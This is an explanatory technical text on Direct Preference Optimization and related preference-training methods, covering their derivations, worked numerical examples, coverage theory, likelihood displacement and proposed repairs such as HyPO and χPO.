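A model can learn from judgements of its answers without a policy gradient. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary classification loss on preference pairs has the same solution as fitting a reward model and running PPO against it. An older supervised method samples many answers, keeps the best ones and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods rely on the KL-penalised objective having a closed-form solution.

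### The exact solution of the penalised objective

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is the average penalised score of the policy's own answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference policy's probability for each answer by its exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

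The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

If we put this into the objective, the reference policy drops out and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself.

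The leaf example confirms this. Answer A had a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of 0, the reference policy gave each a probability of one half, and $\beta$ was 0.5. A's weight is $0.5\times e^{2}\approx 3.69$ and B's is $0.5\times e^{0}=0.5$, so A gets $3.69/4.19$, or 88%. PPO reached the same figure by trial and error and stopped at a penalised score of about 0.72, which is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. In the leaf example, the prior odds are even and the evidence favours A by a factor of $e^2\approx 7.4$, so the posterior odds are 7.4 to 1.

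On this interpretation, the KL penalty would matter even if the reward were perfectly accurate. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody wants a language model that can write only one thing. They also point to a method that gets comparable results by minimising a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. From this they conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models.

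Their argument is about the target, not how to reach it. The formula can't be used directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, the sum has about $10^{470}$ terms. PPO is one way to approximate the target without computing that sum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the proof above is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a distribution that is too hard to compute.

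### Turning the solution into a loss

Rafailov and colleagues got rid of $Z(x)$ by using the formula in reverse. The rearranged equation recovers the reward from its optimal policy, apart from the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, they have the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

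$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute for a given answer. The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$. Each term on the right then becomes an implicit reward, a score that comes from the policy's own probabilities:

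$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with one substitution, the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Once the implicit reward fits the preferences, its optimal policy needs no further search, because it is $\pi_\theta$.

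The substitution doesn't narrow the range of preferences the model can learn. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every family of reward functions related in this way includes one that can be written as an implicit reward. In the leaf example, the best policy's implicit rewards are 0.28 for A and −0.72 for B. Both are 0.72 below the original rewards of 1 and 0, so the gap between them is still 1.

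### A worked example

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the two policies give these probabilities to the answers in a pair:

| | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Trained policy | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Trained divided by reference | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Implicit reward (logarithm of the line above) | 0.41 | −0.69 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is 1.10, and $\sigma(1.10)=0.75$, so the trained policy implies that 75% of people would choose the preferred answer. Comparing the ratios directly gives the same result, since 1.5 to 0.5 is 3 to 1, or 75%. The loss on this pair is $-\log 0.75\approx 0.29$. It was 0.69 at the start of training, when the two policies were identical and the implied preference was 50%.

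The 75% is the predicted share of people who prefer the first answer, not the rate at which the policy writes it. The trained policy writes the first answer only 1.5 times as often as the second, because the reference policy favoured the second by 2 to 1 and training multiplied the odds of the first by 3. The closed-form solution gives the same result. If three people in four prefer the first answer, the reward gap is $\log 3$, and the best policy's odds are $0.5\times 3=1.5$.

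The parameter $\beta$ still controls how far the policy moves. With $\beta=0.1$, the same four probabilities would imply a preference of only 53%. To predict 75%, the policy would have to multiply the reference odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

This multiplication does not depend on how good the reference policy already was. Suppose the reference already matches people's preferences, writing the preferred answer 75% of the time and the other 25%. With $\beta=1$, DPO multiplies the odds by 3 again, and the preferred answer's probability rises to 90%. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, that for a family of losses that includes DPO, improving the policy on prompts where the reference is poor also moves it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference already matched it. But the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective is also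 90% in this example, so PPO would have the same target. The problem comes from the objective, so bringing back reinforcement learning wouldn't fix it.

### What each update does, and what DPO removes

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

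Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The terms in square brackets push the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's probability down. The sigmoid in front scales this push and equals the current probability of the wrong choice under the implicit rewards. The sigmoid is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.25 in the worked example, and would be 0.9 if the policy ranked the pair the wrong way round with 90% confidence. A pair therefore has less effect as the policy becomes more confident in the correct ranking. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

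To compute the loss, an engineer runs the policy and the reference policy over both answers and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens. The core of the original code is only a few lines long. Compared with PPO, training no longer needs:

- a reward model, because the policy's probabilities supply the score;
- sampling, because the answers are already in the dataset;
- a value model, because there are no sampled scores to predict.

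The derivation also explains why DPO needs no value model. PPO subtracts the value model's prediction from each score as a baseline, which makes the updates less noisy. Rafailov and colleagues show that $\beta\log Z(x)$ can serve as this baseline, and this term cancels out of the DPO loss.

PPO typically keeps four networks in memory (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model), and DPO keeps only the first two. As Lambert explains, an engineer can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, which leaves only the policy in memory. DPO still needs the SFT model, the human labels and a choice of $\beta$.

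DPO didn't spread immediately. Rafailov and colleagues had tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it did as well as PPO or better, and other developers took some months to find that it needs unusually low learning rates. The chat model Zephyr-β brought it wide attention in October 2023. Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B then used DPO or a variant of it. Lambert says DPO was influential because it made experiments with preference training much easier to start.

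Many variants change one part of the loss:

- IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$, so training doesn't keep widening the gap on a pair that everyone labels the same way.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) does without pairs and learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad.
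- SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference policy, uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, and asks for the preferred answer to win by a set margin.

With $\beta=1$, the IPO target is 0.5. The gap in the worked example is already 1.10, so IPO would narrow it, while DPO would keep widening it. Lambert thinks the choice among such variants matters far less than the starting model and the data.

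### Imitating the best samples

Filtering answers sampled from the reference policy also gives the exact solution. Each answer is kept with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward any answer can get, and the kept answers follow $\pi^*$. In the leaf example, this rule keeps every A and each B with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Out of 100 samples, about 50 As and 7 Bs remain, so about 88% of the remaining answers are As. SFT on enough of these answers then teaches the model the same distribution that PPO optimizes toward.

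Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. It takes a lot of compute when the reference policy rarely produces a high-scoring answer, because nearly every sample is discarded. Engineers use cruder versions. They sample several answers to each prompt, keep the highest-scoring one (or, for math problems, all the correct ones), run SFT on those, and often repeat the process with the new model. This method has several names, including RAFT, ReST and reinforced fine-tuning. It has no explicit KL penalty, and *Agent Q* (2024) notes that only the limited number of training rounds keeps the policy near its starting point.

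Filtered imitation is closely related to the policy gradient. Suppose a kept answer has a reward of 1 and a discarded answer has a reward of 0. If the policy writes $N$ answers to a prompt and the filter keeps $K$ of them, the policy-gradient estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)=\frac{K}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{kept }i}\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

The discarded answers contribute nothing to the policy gradient, since their reward is zero. The policy gradient is therefore the average gradient of the log-likelihood of the kept answers, multiplied by the success rate $K/N$. SFT on the kept answers follows the same average gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the general formulas for the two methods. They differ only in that the policy gradient samples answers from the model instead of taking them from a dataset, and multiplies each term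 by a reward. Both differences disappear when the dataset consists of the model's own fresh answers and each has a reward of 1.

The success rate still matters when there is more than one prompt. Suppose that the model gets 8 of 10 samples right on an easy problem and 1 of 10 on a hard one. The policy gradient gives the easy problem a total weight of 0.8 and the hard one 0.1. Dividing by $K$ instead of $N$ gives both a weight of 1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that these two choices correspond to different objectives. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, the ordinary policy gradient increases $p$. The average gradient over correct answers increases $\log p$, the log-likelihood of being correct, which can be written as a series:

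$$\log p=-\left[(1-p)+\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}+\frac{(1-p)^3}{3}+\cdots\right]$$

Maximising only the first term is the same as maximising $p$, so in this setting reinforcement learning approximates maximum likelihood, the usual objective of supervised learning. The paper's algorithm changes one line, to divide by the number of correct samples, and it outperformed GRPO on all the tasks and models tested.

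Filtered SFT can weight problems unequally or equally, depending on how many correct answers engineers keep for each one. If they keep all the correct answers, easy problems supply most of the training data, a bias that *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) criticises. If they keep one answer per problem, every problem that the model can solve at all has the same weight.

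### Curated data as reinforcement learning

The match with the policy gradient holds only while the samples are fresh. After a few updates, the kept answers come from an older version of the policy. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what SFT optimises when the filtered dataset stays fixed. They rewrote the expected reward as an average over the reference policy's answers:

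$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,R(y)\right]$$

Then they applied the inequality $u\ge 1+\log u$ to the ratio of probabilities:

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[R(y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}$$

When $R$ is 1 for answers that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on the filtered data, apart from constants. SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The two sides are equal when the policy is the same as the reference policy, and the gap between them grows as the policy moves away from it.

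They used an example with two levers to show how optimizing a loose bound can produce a worse policy. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever gives the same reward half the time. The reference policy pulls each equally often, so the successful pulls include twice as many right pulls as left ones. SFT on these pulls produces a policy that chooses the right lever two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. The reference policy averages 3/4, and always pulling the right lever would average 1. The SFT policy still pulls the left lever a third of the time because it was trained on that lever's successes but not its failures.

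To fix this, Qin and Springenberg weight each kept example by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. If the policy is fully refitted after each reweighting, its odds of choosing the right lever double each time, from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1. Drawing new samples from the updated policy and filtering them again gives the same odds, so the weights substitute for fresh data.

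Let $a(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ passes the filter. After $k$ rounds of filtering and exact fitting, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,a(y)^k$. This is the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective with reward $\log a(y)$ and $\beta = 1/k$. Each extra round is therefore equivalent to reducing the KL penalty, so stopping early keeps the policy close to the reference.

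In their main test on language models, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen worked solutions. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for school students, the weighted version scored 66.7% and plain SFT on the same data scored 56.7%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. The gain was 3.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and 0.4 points on an easier math test. The test also follows the theory only loosely. Another company's model had written the solutions and its probabilities were unavailable, so Qin and Springenberg substituted the starting Qwen model for the reference policy. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later used their method as a baseline and reported better results with its own.

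Their experiments with simulated robots reveal more about what filtering loses. On data from expert controllers, the weighted method roughly matched established offline reinforcement learning algorithms. On data from a controller that was still learning, it scored 85 on a hopping task and 76 on a walking task, while the best of those algorithms scored 95 and 82. This fits the lever example, since filtering discards more useful information when the data contains many failures.

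*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same limitation for language models: without negative examples, a policy tends to stay close to the distribution its samples came from, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Agent Q* reported that filtered imitation tended to perform worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly in reasoning. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found RAFT competitive with PPO and GRPO, and attributed GRPO's main advantage to ignoring prompts for which every answer was wrong. DPO is less exposed to this limitation because every pair contains a rejected answer.

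### Where the information comes from

There is also a general reason to expect supervised learning to be enough. The ICLR Blogposts essay argued that scores from a finished reward model bring in no new human information. By the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, anything computed from people's preference labels alone can't contain more information about their preferences than the labels do. A reward model fitted to the labels can therefore lose some of that information but can't add any, and the same is true of every score it later produces, however many answers the policy writes.

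Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why developers of the most capable models so often use a reward model when, by the inequality, going through one can only lose information.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the reward model learns only from the labels that DPO would use. A reward model built on a larger pretrained model also draws on what that model learned in pretraining. Extra prompts add information about what users ask, though not about which answers they like. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, PPO used additional unlabelled posts and DPO did not.

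The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. The rules of chess determine the best opening move, but nobody can identify it just by reading the rules. A chess program that searches for the move adds no information to the rules, but its output is still useful. Similarly, a reward model and scored samples might make the information in the labels easier for a policy to use.

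### What the equivalence assumes

Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO and PPO have the same ideal solution, and Swamy and colleagues prove versions of this result under explicit conditions. DPO and PPO both usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, so both have a problem when people's choices don't follow it. Three other assumptions matter more for comparing the two methods.

PPO and DPO can settle on different policies, even with unlimited training, if the model isn't flexible enough to represent the optimal solution. The closed-form optimum can be any distribution over answers, but a real network shares its parameters across prompts and may be unable to make one answer more likely without also making a bad answer to another prompt more likely. PPO handles this trade-off by giving more weight to answers that the current policy generates often, while DPO gives more weight to pairs that are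 common in the dataset.

PPO and DPO share an optimum, but training also has to reach it. In practice, PPO stops when its computing budget runs out or the answers start to get worse, and DPO usually makes only a few passes over the data. If they stop before the optimum, the two methods can produce very different models.

Finally, the dataset needs enough labels per pair to show what share of people prefer each answer, but most datasets have only one. The pairs also have to cover the answers that the policy might write. The DPO loss includes only the probabilities of answers in the dataset, so with limited pairs, a policy can minimize the loss while putting its remaining probability on answers that nobody has compared.

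## What training on a fixed set of pairs leaves undetermined

Suppose the leaf question has a third possible answer, C, which claims that leaves rust like old iron. The reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. People compare only A and B, and three in four prefer A. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy writes A three times as often as B. Many policies do that, including these two:

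| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Second policy | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

The losses are equal because they depend only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The second policy gives a false answer more than nine times in ten, and nothing in the dataset discourages it.

A KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples distinguishes the two policies. The penalty is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers the policy writes. The second policy writes C in 92 of every 100 samples, and each C has a log-ratio of 1.02. Across all three answers, the average is 0.77 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). DPO uses the same log-ratios, but only for A and B, because it doesn't sample answers from the policy.

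In RLHF, the reward model also has to score C, which nobody has labelled. If it gives C the same score as B, the first policy is best. The second policy is best only if C scores 2.7 points above A. That could happen, so the penalty discourages the second policy but doesn't rule it out. If the reference policy wrote C only once in a thousand answers, C would need a lead of 8.9 points, or 0.89 with $\beta=0.1$.

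DPO won't necessarily end up at the second policy either. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each answer, DPO would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. The probabilities of A, B and C would end at about 52%, 17% and 30%. But in a real network the scores depend on shared parameters, so an update based on A and B also changes C's score, and the loss doesn't control how.

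### Why RLHF has fewer solutions

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every ideal solution of RLHF also minimises the DPO loss, but some minimisers of the DPO loss are not solutions of RLHF. The first claim follows from the closed-form solution, because the best policy's implicit rewards fit the labels as well as the reward model does.

For the second half, they used a reference policy that gives A and B a probability of one half each and never writes C. The dataset contains one pair, in which A beats B. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is

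$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive, so a policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time is a perfect solution. RLHF can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite if the policy writes something the reference policy never writes.

The example is more extreme than what happens in practice, since real language models give every answer some probability. Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, in which DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the dataset from 11% to 23%. The reward model also scored some answers outside the dataset too high, but PPO's penalty kept their probabilities low.

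Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe the difference in terms of coverage, which is how well the data represent the answers a policy might write. They measure it by the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the data source. A ratio of 100 means the policy writes some answer 100 times as often as the data source does. In the leaf example, the data source never produces C, so any policy that writes C has an infinite ratio.

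Song and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference policy and that DPO and the reward model are equally accurate on its answers, with an average squared error of $\varepsilon$. They then bound how far each method falls short of the best policy:

$$\text{DPO: } O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)\qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } O\big(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

$C_{\text{global}}$ is the largest ratio over all policies, and $C_{\text{local}}$ is the largest ratio over policies within a certain KL distance of the reference. $C_{\text{local}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{global}}$ and can be much smaller. If global coverage fails, DPO has no guarantee, however accurate it is on the answers in the data.

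The result for RLHF assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. If every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, the RLHF policy stays within $2R/\beta$ nats of the reference. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores could fail in the same way as DPO, but they consider this unrealistic because engineers usually clip or normalise rewards. The bound can still be loose. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it allows 20 nats, so the policy could write one answer hundreds of millions of times as often as the reference does.

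Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), a proposed remedy, keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current policy. It needs no reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5%, with GPT-4 as the judge, and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Results for chat were weaker. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered Llama 3's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

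Fresh samples can help even when nobody judges them. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries, which suggests that the penalty accounts for only part of PPO's advantage. The gradient of HyPO's penalty also has the form of a policy gradient, with the negative log-ratio as the reward, so HyPO is not purely supervised.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

DPO trains a model to widen the gap in likelihood between two answers, which it can do while making both less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls during training even as the loss falls. The effect is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it.

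If both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must become more likely, because probabilities add up to 1. Razin and colleagues studied which answers gain, using a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained.

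They explain that a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and has another list of numbers for each word. The better a word's list matches the hidden state, the more likely the model is to choose that word. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list.

Suppose, for illustration, that each list is a single number for how strongly a word agrees: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden state towards agreement. If it moves by 2, the probabilities might change like this:

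| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | 13% |
| Never | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | 10% | 86% |

Training raised the likelihood of "No" relative to "Never" from 17 times to about 125 times, which lowered the loss, but the model now outputs "Yes". Subtracting two similar answers removes what they have in common, which in this case is that both express disagreement.

The same arithmetic can also raise the probability of a good answer that appears in none of the pairs. If a person prefers an explanation with one mistake to an explanation with three, training on that pair favours fewer mistakes, so an explanation with none gains probability at the expense of both. Song and colleagues found this in a simulation with 100 answers, where the pairs covered only 50 and left out the best one. DPO and an online reinforcement learning method both lowered the probability of the preferred answers and raised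 that of the best answer. When the researchers removed the features that the answers shared, DPO raised the average probability of unseen answers regardless of their quality.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states the model produces over each answer. If $H_w$ is the sum for the preferred answer and $H_l$ the sum for the rejected one, their similarity score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

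The first term is large when the answers look alike to the model. The score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. The preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in those with the lowest scores. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

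Their safety experiment, which was meant only to train models to refuse unsafe prompts, gives the clearest case of harm. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model they were about to train and labelled refusals as better than compliance. When both answers were refusals, as they were for more than 70% of the prompts, a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Google's Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%.

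Razin and colleagues sampled these pairs from the model itself, so answers from another model didn't cause the failure. But they sampled them only once, before training. A method that kept sampling during training would have drawn the newly compliant answers, which could then have been marked as worse.

Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary chat training, where many answers are about equally good, but it is riskier where few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about maths, citing several papers in which DPO reduced performance on maths and reasoning.

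### What fresh labels add

HyPO's fresh samples have no labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of on-policy DPO that uses labelled ones. The current policy generates pairs of answers, a preference source labels them, and training on them with the standard DPO loss produces the next policy. The original reference policy stays fixed throughout.

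They compare this with learners that have labels only for pairs from the starting policy. To come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the ideal policy's parameters, the two need roughly these numbers of labelled pairs, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors:

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

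$C$ is a coverage number. It is high when coverage is poor, meaning that the sampled answers vary too little in the ways that matter under the ideal policy. $R$ limits how far the ideal policy can be from the starting one. $C$ multiplies the entire precision term in the offline formula, but only a logarithm in the on-policy formula. The table assumes $C=1000$ and $R=5$.

| Target error | Offline | On-policy |
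|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 250,000 |

Once the target error is small enough for the $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term to dominate, the advantage of on-policy training stays at $C/R^2$, a factor of 40 in this example.

On-policy training has an advantage because coverage improves during training. The first batch has to be about as large as $C$, since the starting policy rarely produces the informative answers. Training on it brings the policy closer to the ideal, so it produces those answers more often. The next batch of the same size is therefore more informative and reduces the error further. Kim and colleagues infer that large batches may be useful early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

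The proof requires strong assumptions. The policies, including the ideal one, must be linear softmax models, which means that the logarithm of each answer's probability relative to the starting policy is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for the prompt. The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model and come from the true preferences. If their source is biased, the policy converges to the biased preferences. The offline result is also a worst case, with a starting policy chosen to make learning hard.

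The faster learner in this comparison uses DPO, so the comparison is not between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. The offline limit applies to any method that learns only from labelled pairs sampled from the starting policy, including PPO with a reward model fitted to those pairs. On-policy DPO does better because each round adds new information about people's preferences, so its advantage doesn't violate the data-processing inequality.

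Reward models supplied the labels. On Reddit summaries, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model either for five rounds on fresh pairs (on-policy) or for five passes over the first round's pairs (offline). The on-policy model kept improving, while the offline one levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. For chat, they trained Llama 3 8B and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. Before this training, the model scored 32.0%. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes, and on-policy DPO scored 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in successive rounds. The on-policy models also received more labels, so these results don't separate the effect of fresher data from that of more data.

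Kim and colleagues also studied training on the difference between two reward scores instead of on a choice. A score difference has no random labelling noise, so under similar assumptions the error falls as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$, until it reaches the reward model's own error. REBEL, an existing method of this kind, measures each policy's distance from the previous round's policy, so the effect of the reward accumulates. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the accumulated reward reached 44.1% in the fifth round and was still improving.

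Their theory also offers a way to avoid the coverage problem from the start. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution. They compute this distribution before training, and it favours the prompts and answers that most reduce the largest uncertainty in the model's predictions. For the leaf question, if the three answers had separate features, it would include C as often as A and B. Two rounds are then enough, with about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $d$ is the number of features, so the number of labels no longer depends on coverage.

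They didn't test this design on a language model. It requires a fixed set of features and a separate calculation for every prompt, which would be hard with so many possible answers. But the design suggests that choosing comparisons well can partly replace repeated sampling.

### Repairs that keep the data fixed

Collecting new labels is expensive, so many researchers have tried to fix the offline loss. The simplest repair adds an SFT term that rewards the policy for writing the preferred answer:

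$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\eta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the weight of the new term. In the leaf example, when A is the preferred answer and $\eta=1$, the term adds 0.51 to the first policy's loss and 2.81 to the second's, so the two losses are no longer equal.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derived this term from pessimism, the principle of assuming the worst about whatever the data leaves open. They look for the policy that does best when scored by a reward model that fits the labels but gives that policy's answers low scores. Under their assumptions, the data only has to cover the policy one hopes to match, not every possible policy. Pessimism can keep a policy away from C, but it can't show whether C was better than A.

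In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) dispute that this guarantee applies to real models. The guarantee requires the set of available policies to be convex, meaning the average of any two policies must also be available. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without it. They propose χPO, which replaces the log-ratio $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster than the KL penalty when a policy makes a rare answer common.

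One of their examples shows the difference. A safe answer has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 50%. Two rare answers have a reference probability of 5% each. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the data, and the learner confuses them. All remaining answers have a reward of 0. With $\beta=0.1$, their formulas give these results:

| | Safe answer | Bad rare answer | Average true reward |
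|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

A larger $\beta$ would protect DPO, but its average reward would reach only about 0.34. Going back to PPO wouldn't help, since the same mistaken rewards would give it the same optimal policy. This limits the advantage that Song and colleagues found for RLHF, because a KL penalty on fresh samples does little to protect against a large error in the reward for a rare answer.

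χPO doesn't settle the original leaf example either. Its loss distinguishes the two policies, but with only A and B compared, many different probabilities for C still fit the labels equally well. Its guarantee also needs a limit on the range of implicit rewards, to exclude policies that favour an unseen answer too strongly.

Another approach is to choose the pairs more carefully. In their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Training on the full dataset with an added SFT term also prevented the fall, but improved the refusal rate less.

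Xu and colleagues found that filtering has a drawback. They trained Llama 2 7B on pairs labeled for both safety and helpfulness. Each successive row of the table adds one repair, and higher is better in both columns.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| With SFT on safe answers first | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
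| Also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |

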